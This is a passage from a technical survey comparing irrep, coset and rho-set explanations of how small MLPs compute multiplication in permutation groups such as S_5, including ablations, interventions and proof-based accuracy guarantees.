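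l(x) = aᵀρ(x)b, r(y) = bᵀρ(y)c, u(z) = aᵀρ(z)c.

The product l(x)r(y) is then aᵀρ(x)bbᵀρ(y)c. If the vectors b of many neurons are spread evenly over all directions, the matrices bbᵀ average to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves a multiple of aᵀρ(x)ρ(y)c = aᵀρ(xy)c. Multiplying by u(z) and averaging over a and c in the same way gives a multiple of the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). The terms that contain only l(x)² or r(y)² cancel. So the network as a whole can carry out the three steps of the irrep account even though no neuron stores or multiplies a matrix.

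He and colleagues do not prove that the vectors spread out evenly in noncommutative groups. Their proof that the resulting network answers every input correctly covers only a class of commutative groups. They confirm the result by experiment for other groups, including a noncommutative group of 21 elements. The argument also does not carry over directly to the networks of 2023, because a ReLU does not square its input, so Wu and colleagues describe the ReLU step in the original account as a black box.

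Chughtai and colleagues also found a pattern that their account does not predict. When they plotted the input embeddings of an S_5 network with t-SNE, the permutations clustered into cosets of a twelve-element subgroup. Other runs gave other subgroups, and because t-SNE involves randomness, the researchers were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

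## Permutation groups: the account by cosets

Stander and colleagues trained the same MLP on S_5 and S_6 and at first found, as Chughtai and colleagues had, neurons whose values came from a few specific irreps. They then plotted a histogram of one neuron's response to the left input. The 120 values fell into a few tight groups, and the permutations in each group formed a coset of F_20, the 20-element subgroup of S_5 made up of the maps that send a number t to pt + q modulo 5, with p not zero. Almost every other neuron had the same pattern, with one subgroup or another. They concluded that the network computes which cosets the product xy lies in and combines these memberships to find the answer, which is the coset account.

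### The sign neuron

The simplest neurons of this kind use A_5, the subgroup of even permutations. For example, a neuron might respond to the left input x with 1 if x is even and −1 if x is odd, and to the right input y with −1 if y is even and 1 if y is odd.

| x | y | Sum of the two responses | After the ReLU | Product xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
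| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

If the neuron fires, the product is odd. When it outputs 0, the product is even in only two of the three possible cases, because the ReLU turns the −2 in the last row into 0, matching the first two rows. A second neuron with both responses reversed fires only in the last row, so the two outputs add up to 2 for every odd product and 0 for every even one. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for the sign.

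The irrep account describes these neurons equally well. If s and t are the signs of x and y, the two neurons together compute |s − t|, which equals 1 − st, and st is the product of the two sign matrices. The two accounts differ only in how they describe the rest of the network.

### Neurons for other subgroups

No other useful subgroup of S_5 is normal, so the cosets of x and y do not in general determine the coset of xy. But a right coset on the left and a left coset on the right can still match, as when any x in H(1 3) times any y in (1 3)H gave an element of H in S_3. A coset neuron detects such matches. To write one down, choose two points a and b, give every point a number v, and set

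l(x) = v(x⁻¹(b)) and r(y) = −v(y(a)).

Here x⁻¹(b) is the point that x sends to b, and y(a) is the point that y sends a to. Since xy applies y first and then x, it sends a to b exactly when these two points are the same. If v takes a different value at every point, the two contributions cancel in exactly that case, so the sum l(x) + r(y) is zero exactly when xy sends a to b.

In S_3, let v take the values 1, 0 and −1 at the points 1, 2 and 3, and let a = 1 and b = 3. The neuron's pre-activations are as follows.

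| | y sends 1 to 1: e, (2 3) | y sends 1 to 2: (1 2), (1 2 3) | y sends 1 to 3: (1 3), (1 3 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x sends 1 to 3: (1 3), (1 3 2) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| x sends 2 to 3: (2 3), (1 2 3) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| x sends 3 to 3: e, (1 2) | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The zeros lie on the diagonal. For example, the pair (2 3) and (1 2) belongs to the middle cell, and the product (2 3)(1 2) is the cycle (1 3 2), which sends 1 to 3.

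The rows group x by right cosets of the stabiliser of 3, and the columns group y by left cosets of the stabiliser of 1, a conjugate subgroup. The permutations that send 1 to 3 form a coset of both kinds. Stander and colleagues call this the shared coset, and the neuron detects whether xy lies in it.

Their own example in S_5 uses the stabiliser of 1 for the left input and the stabiliser of 5 for the right, with v equal to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 at the points 1 to 5. The sum is zero exactly when xy sends 5 to 1. They describe the shared coset as the permutations that send 1 to 5, but if the right-hand factor acts first, those are the inverses of the permutations in the coset. The five values must differ, and both inputs must use the same five with opposite signs, but the values need not be evenly spaced.

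The ReLU again loses half of the signal. In the S_5 example there are 25 combinations of a right coset for x and a left coset for y, all equally common. The sum is zero in five of them, positive in ten and negative in ten. The neuron fires in the ten positive cases, and xy then certainly does not send 5 to 1. It is silent in the other fifteen, so silence leaves only a one-in-three chance that xy does send 5 to 1. A neuron with the opposite signs fires in the ten negative cases. If p stands for the sum, the two together give

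ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) = |p|,

which is zero on the shared coset and positive everywhere else.

### From memberships to an answer

S_5 permutes five points, so there are 25 ordered pairs (a, b), and for each pair we can ask whether xy sends a to b. The answers form a 5 × 5 table with exactly one yes in every row and column. This table is the permutation matrix of xy, so it identifies the product uniquely. Stander and colleagues examined the output weights and report that the networks use almost exactly this code.

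Since a firing neuron rules something out, the natural output weights lower the scores of all candidates z that send a to b. If each of the 25 questions has a pair of opposite neurons, the total penalty on a candidate is

Σ |v(x⁻¹(z(a))) − v(y(a))|, summed over all points a.

The correct answer gets no penalty, because every term is zero when z = xy. Any other candidate sends at least one point to the wrong place and gets a positive penalty. With the values of v from the S_3 example, x = (1 3) and y = (1 2), the penalties are:

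| Candidate z | (1 2 3) | (1 3) | (2 3) | e | (1 3 2) | (1 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The product (1 3)(1 2) is indeed (1 2 3). The penalties of the wrong answers depend partly on the arbitrary values of v. The swaps (1 3) and (1 2) each agree with the correct answer on one point, but one gets a penalty of 2 and the other a penalty of 4. If several pairs of neurons test the same condition with different values of v, these differences tend to average out, and the penalty approaches a multiple of the number of points that z sends to the wrong place. Trained networks have such duplicates. An earlier version of the paper shows one network with four neurons that test whether xy keeps 1 in place. Any one of them may be inactive on a product that moves 1, but all four are rarely inactive at once.

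This construction is small enough for the networks that the researchers trained. It needs 50 neurons for S_5, and the MLP has 128. The entry-by-entry matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues sketched would need more than 128. They also left unexplained how ReLU neurons would do that multiplication. This construction doesn't require neurons to multiply, because every step is a sum or a ReLU.

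The five points can be replaced by the cosets of any subgroup, since a permutation moves left cosets around just as it moves points. F_20 has six cosets, so its neurons use six values of v and determine 36 memberships instead of 25. The sign neuron is the same construction with the two cosets of A_5. Stander and colleagues note that the full decoding works for every subgroup of S_5 except A_5. (S_5 itself also fails, since it has only one coset.) The permutations that leave every coset in place form a normal subgroup. For A_5 these are the 60 even permutations, so membership in its cosets does not distinguish them from one another. For any smaller subgroup, only the identity leaves every coset in place, so the memberships identify the product.

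### Measuring concentration on cosets

To find out which neurons work in this way, Stander and colleagues defined a score for a function f on the group and a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on gH) / Var(f), summed over the cosets gH.

The score's numerator adds up the variances of f within the cosets, and its denominator is the variance of f over the whole group. If f is constant on every coset, the score is 0. A neuron has two such functions, one for each input. For the left input, the sum has to run over the right cosets Hg, because the construction sorts x by right cosets. A program can try every subgroup, even all 1,455 subgroups of S_6, and keep the one with the lowest score.

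The whole group has only one coset, so it always scores exactly 1 on this measure, and the lowest score in the search is therefore at most 1. The trivial subgroup {e} must be excluded from the search because its cosets have one element each and therefore zero variance, which gives it a score of 0 for any function. For other subgroups, the score depends on the number of cosets, because the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them. With k cosets, a function unrelated to H scores roughly k. The share of variance that the cosets explain is 1 − C_H/k.

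The score sums the variances within cosets rather than averaging them, so a score of 1 for F_20 means that its six cosets already explain five-sixths of the variance. A score below 1 is therefore a stricter requirement than it may appear. Stander and colleagues write that at a score of 1 or more, restricting the function to cosets at best leaves its variance unchanged, but that would be true of an average, not a sum. Summing also helps identify the largest subgroup that fits. A function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup of H, and with a little random noise, an average would favour the smallest of these subgroups. The sum favours the largest because it counts the noise once for every coset.

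The neuron from the histogram shows how the pattern develops. After 100,000 steps of training, it scored 2.96 for F_20, so the cosets explained about half of its variance, and only one of the six cosets was clearly separate from the others. By 130,000 steps, its total variance had grown from 5.23 to 9.06, but its score had dropped below 10⁻⁵. In a typical network, the neurons' median score falls from about 1 to almost zero while the validation loss decreases.

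Across the 128 S_5 networks and 100 S_6 networks, more than 99.2% of the hidden neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup. Stander and colleagues report that the vast majority of these scored below 10⁻⁶, though their ablations suggest a slightly lower share for S_5. In the median network, 24 of the 128 neurons scored 10⁻⁵ or more and 42 scored 10⁻⁷ or more, so between two-thirds and four-fifths were below 10⁻⁶. Most neurons are therefore constant on cosets to within a very small error. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, also report coset and approximate-coset circuits in MLPs trained on the symmetries of regular polygons.

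### Ablations

A neuron can have a clear pattern without contributing to the answer, so Stander and colleagues removed neurons according to their scores. When they removed those with a score of 1 or more, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This is a weak test because fewer than one neuron in a hundred has such a score, or about one per network.

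Lower thresholds are more informative. Removing every neuron with a score of 10⁻⁵ or more takes out 24 neurons in the median network, yet at least three-quarters of the networks kept an accuracy of 100%. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, accuracy began to fall in the worst-performing quarter. At 10⁻⁷, it fell sharply in many networks, but the median network still answered every input correctly after losing 42 neurons, a third of its hidden layer. So in most networks, the neurons that are closest to constant on cosets are enough for the task. Stander and colleagues also removed neurons starting with the most concentrated, and conclude that these account for the largest part of the performance.

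In the earlier version of the paper, Stander and colleagues selected neurons differently, keeping only those with more than 90% of their weight in a single irrep. Accuracy stayed perfect over 24 runs on S_6 and averaged 98.2% over 107 runs on S_5. Removing these neurons instead reduced accuracy to 4% and 8%. They presented this as evidence for coset circuits, but they selected the neurons using only irreps, so the same results could also support the irrep account. Ablating neurons shows whether they matter, but it can't determine which of two descriptions is right if the same neurons fit both.

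### Interventions on the mechanism

Stander and colleagues therefore also altered the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. The table gives the averages over the 128 S_5 networks. Uniform guessing would give 0.8% accuracy and a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Left and right embeddings change places | 1% | 4.76 |
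| Both inputs' contributions change sign | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Only the left contribution changes sign | 0% | 22.39 |
| Only the right contribution changes sign | 0% | 22.36 |
| Absolute value replaces the ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Weak noise centred on 0 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stronger noise centred on 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Stronger noise centred on 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Stronger noise centred on −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

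Swapping the embeddings tests whether the two inputs carry different information, right cosets for x and left cosets for y. Accuracy drops to chance, as the account predicts. But the network learned its two embedding tables separately, and the weights applied to each table fit only that table, so a swap would probably ruin the accuracy of a network using almost any algorithm.

The sign changes test the cancellation. Reversing both contributions turns the sum p into −p, which is zero for the same inputs, so the network works as before. If only one contribution changes sign, the neurons are inactive for the wrong pairs of cosets, and the sign neurons indicate the opposite parity for every input. This explains why accuracy drops to 0% rather than to chance, and why the loss is much worse than it would be from guessing.

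Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value gives each neuron the signal it would otherwise need a partner to supply, and the loss drops by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues call this a very strange property and count it against the irrep account, which does not predict it. But the drop has a simple explanation. The ReLU of p equals p/2 + |p|/2, and p/2 is a term in x plus a term in y, which cannot identify the product. Using |p| instead removes p/2 and doubles |p|/2. Doubling the differences between logits roughly squares a small loss, and the square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the doubling alone accounts for most of the drop. The calculation does not involve cosets, which agrees with the later finding that the interventions do not distinguish the two accounts.

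The noise tests check whether neurons mark a match by outputting zero. If they do, noise that raises the pre-activations should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because neurons that should output zero become active. Accuracy is indeed 88% with noise centred on 1 and 98% with noise centred on −1. However, the reported accuracy and loss cannot both be plain averages over the same answers. When a network answers wrongly, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that answer is at least 0.69. With 12% wrong answers, the average loss should be at least 0.08, but the table lists 0.029.

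### The case against the irrep account

Stander and colleagues confirmed much of what Chughtai and colleagues had measured. The weights concentrate on a few irreps, the logits correlate with the characters of those irreps, and the network depends on the parts involved. But except for the sign irrep, they could not replicate the look-up table of irrep matrices in the embeddings and output weights, or the multiplication of such matrices in the hidden layer.

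They also point to things that the original irrep account does not explain, especially the concentration on cosets. Most functions in the 16 dimensions of the standard irrep are not constant on the cosets of any large subgroup. For a random function in this space, the five right cosets of a given point's stabiliser explain on average only a quarter of the variance, which corresponds to a score of 3.75. Scores below 10⁻⁶ therefore do not follow from the choice of irrep, and training must have picked out very unusual functions within it.

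Another of their arguments is that subgroups and irreps do not correspond one to one. Apart from {e} and the whole group, S_5 has 17 types of subgroup if conjugate ones count once, but only six nontrivial irreps. Most membership functions spread over several irreps. The table gives some of the larger subgroups, leaving out the constant part of each function. In these rows, each share is proportional to the dimension of its irrep. (Stander and colleagues print the two shares for S_3 × S_2 the other way round.)

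| Subgroup | Elements | Cosets | Irreps in its membership function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_5, the even permutations | 60 | 2 | sign, 100% |
| S_4, the stabiliser of a point | 24 | 5 | standard, 100% |
| F_20 | 20 | 6 | one five-dimensional irrep, 100% |
| S_3 × S_2, which keeps a pair of points together | 12 | 10 | standard, 44%; the other five-dimensional irrep, 56% |
| A_4, the even permutations that fix a point | 12 | 10 | standard, 44%; sign-standard, 44%; sign, 11% |
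| D_10, the symmetries of a pentagon | 10 | 12 | the two five-dimensional irreps, 45% each; the rest sign |

Stander and colleagues use D_10 as an example. Its neurons lie in one of the five-dimensional irreps in some runs and in the other in other runs. They say the behaviour is identical, although the irrep account would treat these as two circuits. The behaviour is not quite identical. F_20 contains D_10, and each coset of F_20 consists of two cosets of D_10 with opposite parity. A function that is constant on the cosets of D_10 and lies only in the irrep of F_20 takes the same value on both halves, so it is constant on the cosets of F_20. A function in the other five-dimensional irrep takes opposite values on the two halves. In this case, the two kinds of neuron differ in a way that can be seen from the irrep but not from the label D_10.

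The output weights of two neurons tied to the same coset have an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons whose subgroups are only conjugate, such as the stabilisers of 1 and 2, the average is −0.2%, although such neurons often share an irrep. Stander and colleagues conclude that the network groups its neurons by coset rather than by irrep. The −0.2% is close to what the coset code requires. If the output weights simply mark the candidates that send a to b, the weights for two different pairs (a, b) have an average correlation of −4%. But the irrep account, as Chughtai and colleagues stated it, makes no prediction about the output weights of single neurons, so the figures support the coset code without contradicting the older claim.

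### Why the logits cannot decide

The two accounts describe different computations, but in the main case they predict the same output. Suppose that a network scores each candidate z by counting the cosets that z shares with xy. For a point a, the permutations xy and z lie in the same left coset of the stabiliser of a exactly when they send a to the same place. The count is therefore the number of points on which they agree. The standard irrep scores a candidate by the same number minus one, so

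number of shared cosets = standard character of xyz⁻¹ + 1.

The extra 1 is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the probabilities. A network that multiplied 4 × 4 matrices and took traces would give the same answers, with the same confidence, as one that counted shared cosets.

The correlation of 0.767 that Chughtai and colleagues measured between the logits and the standard character is thus also a correlation with the number of shared cosets, once the average is subtracted. Stander and colleagues prove this relationship between characters and shared cosets for any subgroup whose cosets give a permutation representation with only two irreducible parts, the trivial irrep and one other. In S_5, the point stabilisers, F_20 and A_5 meet this condition. A network that uses F_20 can score candidates by shared cosets, and its logits will follow the character of a five-dimensional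 irrep.

Some of the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the sign-standard irrep, which does not fit this pattern because no subgroup has a membership function in that irrep alone. Even here, though, the logits don't determine how the network computes them. The sign-standard character is the standard character times the sign, so a network could produce it by counting agreements and reversing the result for candidates of the wrong parity. The cosets of A_4 provide enough information to do this, because they record both where a point goes and whether the permutation is even.

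The two accounts also overlap in what they predict about the weights. Apart from a constant, the functions v(x⁻¹(b)) and v(y(a)) belong entirely to the standard irrep. A network made of such coset neurons would therefore pass the test that 93% of the embedding lies in the standard irrep. Both accounts also predict the sharp concentration on a few irreps that both teams found.

The best evidence for the coset account comes from the responses of single neurons, but it doesn't cover the whole proposed mechanism. The score C_H is computed for each input separately. It shows that l(x) is constant on right cosets and r(y) on left cosets, but not that the two sets of values cancel for the correct pairs, or how the output weights use the result. Because of this gap, when Wu and colleagues tried to use coset concentration to guarantee a network's accuracy, they had to assume the worst case for everything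 the description leaves open, and the resulting bounds were vacuous.

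## Joining the two accounts and proving a network's accuracy from them

In the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S_5, every neuron they examined fits both older descriptions. Its response to an input comes from the matrix entries of one irrep and is constant on cosets. To find out why, they looked at which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses, and found that the combinations come from small sets of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. They call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for an irrep.

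### Vectors that an irrep permutes

The permutation matrices of S_5 permute the five basis vectors of five-dimensional space. If we subtract from each basis vector its component along the direction (1,1,1,1,1), we get five vectors b₁ to b₅ in a four-dimensional space. The standard irrep ρ acts on this space and permutes these vectors, so ρ(g)bⱼ is the vector labelled g(j). The five vectors have the same length, and any two form an angle of about 104 degrees. They are the four-dimensional counterpart of the corners of an equilateral triangle, which form a ρ-set for S_3. Wu and colleagues recovered a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S_4, and an icosahedron from one trained on A_5.

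Cosets come from the stabilisers of these vectors. The matrices that leave b₅ in place belong to the 24 permutations that fix the point 5. These permutations form a subgroup, and any number computed from ρ(g)b₅ is the same throughout each of its left cosets. Most vectors in the four-dimensional space don't have this property, because the 120 matrices send such a vector to 120 different places.

### The circuit

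For a ρ-set B, each neuron has a pair of vectors b and b′ from B. All the neurons of the circuit also share one further vector a, which need not belong to B. Up to scaling, the neuron's response to x, its response to y and its effect on the candidate z are

- l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a
- r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′
- u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′.

There is one neuron for each ordered pair, or several whose combined weight is the same for every pair. Together they contribute

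f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU( bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ ), summed over all b and b′ in B.

For the standard irrep, these are the coset neurons of Stander and colleagues. If b = bᵢ, b′ = bⱼ and v(p) = aᵀbₚ, then l(x) = v(x⁻¹(i)) and r(y) = −v(y(j)). These sum to zero when xy sends j to i. The output weight is −4/5 for candidates that send j to i and 1/5 for all others, so a firing neuron lowers the scores of only the first group.

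The new finding is that all 25 pairs share the same a, and therefore the same five values of v, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons instead of 50. The coset construction needed a second neuron with opposite signs for each pair to remove the linear half of the ReLU's output. With shared values, these linear terms cancel across pairs. Without the ReLU, the penalty on a candidate z would be the sum of v(x⁻¹(z(j))) − v(y(j)) over all five points j, which is zero because both terms run through the same five values.

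To reach this description, Wu and colleagues fitted, for each neuron, the matrix that turns the entries of ρ(x) into l(x), and did the same for r and u. Each fitted matrix had rank one, so two vectors are enough to describe it. One of these vectors was the same for both inputs and nearly constant across neurons. The others formed tight clusters, and every matrix of the irrep mapped each cluster centre close to another one.

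The sign irrep has a smaller circuit. Its two sign neurons give 1 − st, where s and t are the signs of x and y. The output weights multiply this by minus the sign of z, and the output bias adds the sign of z back, leaving st times the sign of z. This role for the bias is missing from the coset account.

### Symmetry in both inputs

The double sum looks as if it depends on x, y and z separately, but a change of variables removes most of that dependence. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices are orthogonal, so the transpose of ρ(x) is ρ(x⁻¹), and the three expressions in the sum become

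- bᵀρ(x)a = cᵀa
- aᵀρ(y)b′ = aᵀc′
- bᵀρ(z)b′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′.

As b runs through the ρ-set, so does c, since ρ(x⁻¹) only shuffles the set. The same holds for b′ and c′. The circuit's output is therefore

f(z | x, y) = −Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ · ReLU( aᵀ(c − c′) ), summed over all c and c′ in B.

The inputs now appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Multiplying x on the left by g and y on the right by h only relabels the candidate answers, so the correct answer has the same margin over the others for every pair of inputs.

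The identity scores highest because the largest penalties are multiplied by zero there. The ReLU is zero whenever c = c′, and cᵀc′ is largest for these pairs. For the standard irrep, Wu and colleagues prove that the identity reaches the maximum whatever the vector a. If a gives two points the same value of v, however, the permutation that swaps them scores just as high, so a network needs five different values for the identity to be the only maximum.

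For S_3, with v equal to 1, 0 and −1 at the points 1, 2 and 3, the following penalties cover all 36 pairs of inputs.

| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | e | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A character would give all three swaps the same score, but here (1 3) gets a lower score than the other two. A weighted sum of characters can explain only 80% of the variance in these scores. For one standard circuit in S_5 with evenly spaced values of v, it can explain 53%.

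This suggests that some of the variance that characters leave unexplained in the S_5 logits of Chughtai and colleagues may be an exact part of the computation. Chughtai and colleagues attributed that variance to the ReLU approximating multiplication poorly, but the logits can depend on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ alone and still distinguish permutations of the same cycle type.

The symmetry also distinguishes these circuits from the pizza procedure for modular addition, which sums over a single phase and keeps a factor that depends on x − y. Summing over pairs of vectors removes any such factor but requires |B|² neurons.

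### Irrep sparsity and coset concentration

Wu and colleagues use the ρ-set to relate the two older observations. They call a function f on the group a projected ρ-set if f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and has a stabiliser larger than the identity. Such a function is irrep-sparse because it combines entries of one irrep's matrices. It is also coset-concentrated because ρ(g)b is constant on each coset of b's stabiliser.

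Neither property implies the other. The character of the standard irrep of S_5 is irrep-sparse but, like that of S_3, not coset-concentrated, because it reaches its maximum only at the identity. The membership function of D_10 is coset-concentrated but has components in three nontrivial irreps. Membership functions always contain a constant part, so none lies in a single nontrivial irrep. Stander and colleagues had proved which irreps a coset-concentrated function may contain, but their result doesn't explain why the trained neurons each contain exactly one and no constant part.

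The paper also claims the converse, that any function with both properties is a projected ρ-set. The proof needs a condition the paper doesn't state, that the irrep occurs only once when the group permutes the cosets. Without this condition, the claim is false. One counterexample is the function on S_5 that adds 1 if g sends 3 to 1, adds 1 if g sends 4 to 2, and subtracts 2/5. It lies entirely in the standard irrep and is constant on the left cosets of the six-element subgroup that fixes both 3 and 4. But it equals b₁ᵀρ(g)b₃ + b₂ᵀρ(g)b₄, and no single pair of vectors gives the same function. The equivalence holds for every subgroup of S_5 with at least eight elements. Wu and colleagues also measured the rank of the matrices directly, so their description of the neurons doesn't depend on the lemma.

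Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, write that Wu and colleagues unified the two accounts, and they treat the ρ-set claim as essentially equivalent to the matrices having rank one. Rank one is a weaker condition, because it allows b to be any vector, and for most vectors the cosets disappear. The distinction matters when comparing these circuits with the theory of He and colleagues for networks that square their inputs. That theory also gives rank-one matrices, but it requires the vector shared by the two inputs to spread over many directions, whereas Wu and colleagues find one shared vector for the whole circuit and a few discrete positions for the other vectors.

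### Why the standard irrep is more common

Chughtai and colleagues left open why networks trained on S_5 learn the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard one, although both have dimension 4. The size of the ρ-sets may explain this. In the sign-standard irrep, odd permutations also reverse a vector's direction, so a set that contains b₁ must also contain −b₁. The smallest ρ-set therefore has ten vectors instead of five, which raises the number of pairs from 25 to 100.

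| Irrep of S_5 | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Pairs of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional, from the cosets of F_20 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 10 | 100 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

(Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the other five-dimensional irrep, but the stabiliser they give has 12 elements, and 120/12 is 10.)

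The hidden layer's 128 neurons are enough for several copies of the standard circuit but only one of the sign-standard circuit, and too few for a complete six-dimensional circuit. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues, who often found the standard irrep and never found the six-dimensional one. The sign-standard circuit's count of 100 neurons is not a strict minimum. Its ten vectors come in opposite pairs, and keeping only one vector of each pair on the left input gives the same logits up to scale with 50 neurons, which is still twice as many as the standard irrep needs.

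The explanation is less convincing for the irreps in the middle of the table. Wu and colleagues report that the order of the set sizes matches the order of the frequencies. But Chughtai and colleagues described the sign-standard and the two five-dimensional irreps as about equally common, although one of them needs 36 neurons and the others about 100. If the number of neurons is the limit, wider networks should also learn the larger sets more often, yet Chughtai and colleagues saw no noticeable change between 32 and 256 neurons. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open problem how likely each irrep is at a given width and strength of weight decay.

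### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their description with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than it takes to run the network on every input. The proof's length then measures how much the explanation compresses the network, and the accuracy the proof guarantees measures how well the explanation fits.

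Gross and colleagues developed the method on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it. Running one of them on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that treats attention and copying as separate steps takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Further simplifications reduce the computation to about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these proofs guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantee drops because a proof must cover the worst case for everything that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. When many small errors pass through several matrices, the worst case can be orders of magnitude larger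 than the actual error.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes the explanation and the weights of a network trained on a group, and in four steps produces a guarantee of the network's accuracy.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealised network's margin, the smallest amount by which the correct logit exceeds any other.
3. For each pair of inputs, it computes an upper limit on how much the differences between logits can change from the idealised network to the real one.
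4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On these pairs, the real network must also give the correct answer.

If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower because the idealised network matches the real one poorly and the limit in step 3 becomes too large.

Bi-equivariance makes step 2 cheap. The idealised network has the same margin everywhere, so the program needs to run it on only one pair of inputs. For step 3, write h for the list of hidden activations and U for the output weights, and mark the idealised versions with an asterisk. The change in any one logit is then at most

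‖U − U\*‖ · ‖h‖ + ‖U\*‖ · ‖h − h\*‖ + the largest change in the bias,

where the norm of the output weights is that of the largest row, the weights for one candidate. The program has to compute the 128 activations for each of the 14,400 pairs, but not the 120 logits that follow from them. Its running time therefore grows with the square of the group's order, while running the network on every input takes time proportional to the cube.

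### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 MLPs trained on S_5 from different random starts. They also wrote a program for the coset account.

| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks without a known deviation | 91.7% | not reported separately |
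| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averages 50.4%, but it is close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. It is at least 95% for 45 networks. Inspection showed that each of the other 45 networks without a satisfactory explanation deviates from the circuit in one of two ways.

In some networks, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron. The change of variables then leaves a dependence on x and y inside the ReLU, so the symmetry argument fails. These networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights, so they may have converged to a worse solution. Their vectors still lie in a two-dimensional plane, which suggests a structure that Wu and colleagues have not worked out. Other networks lack neurons for some pairs of vectors. They may approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular-addition networks studied by Yip and colleagues approximate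 an integral, but this is a conjecture.

The description fits other groups less well. One of these deviations appears in 48% of networks for S_4 and 78% for A_5, where missing pairs are much more common. Wu and colleagues connect this with ρ-sets that are large relative to the group. They also tried to guarantee low loss instead of high accuracy, but obtained no useful bounds even for S_5.

In the networks that fit, replacing all the weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss every time. This adds to the evidence from the guarantee, because it shows that the parts the circuit leaves out are not helping. The time saving is less impressive. The program is only about three times faster than running every input, and its 0.75 seconds cover checking the explanation but not finding it. Wu and colleagues ran the clustering several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee,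 which is legitimate because any guarantee the program gives is valid.

The coset account fails because its original form doesn't specify the values of v, the exact output weights or the bias. The program for cosets also needs a minimum activation for each coset separately, so it cannot use the cancellation across the 25 pairs. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the limits on their distance to the real networks were far larger than those margins. The gap between 50.4% and 0% therefore doesn't show that representations describe the networks better than cosets do. For the standard irrep, the ρ-set neurons are coset neurons, and one could state the whole circuit using only the points i and j and the five values of v.

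### Interventions and proofs as evidence

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had offered as evidence for the coset account, using 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53, a group whose only proper subgroup is the identity. Exchanging the two embeddings reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 3.85%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced it to zero, while reversing both left it at 99.69%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. Accuracy was 49.8% with noise centred on 1 and 83.2% with noise centred on −1. All of these effects were in the same direction as in S_5.

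The interventions therefore detect something that the two kinds of network share. In both, neurons add a function of x to a function of y, and the set of neurons behaves much the same if all the sums change sign. A different outcome would have counted against the coset account, but this one does little to support it. The account for S_5 requires neurons that are constant on exact cosets and cancel for specific pairs of them. A network for addition modulo 53 arguably uses approximate cosets in the sense of McCracken and colleagues, which would make the comparison less clean, but approximate cosets do not meet that requirement.

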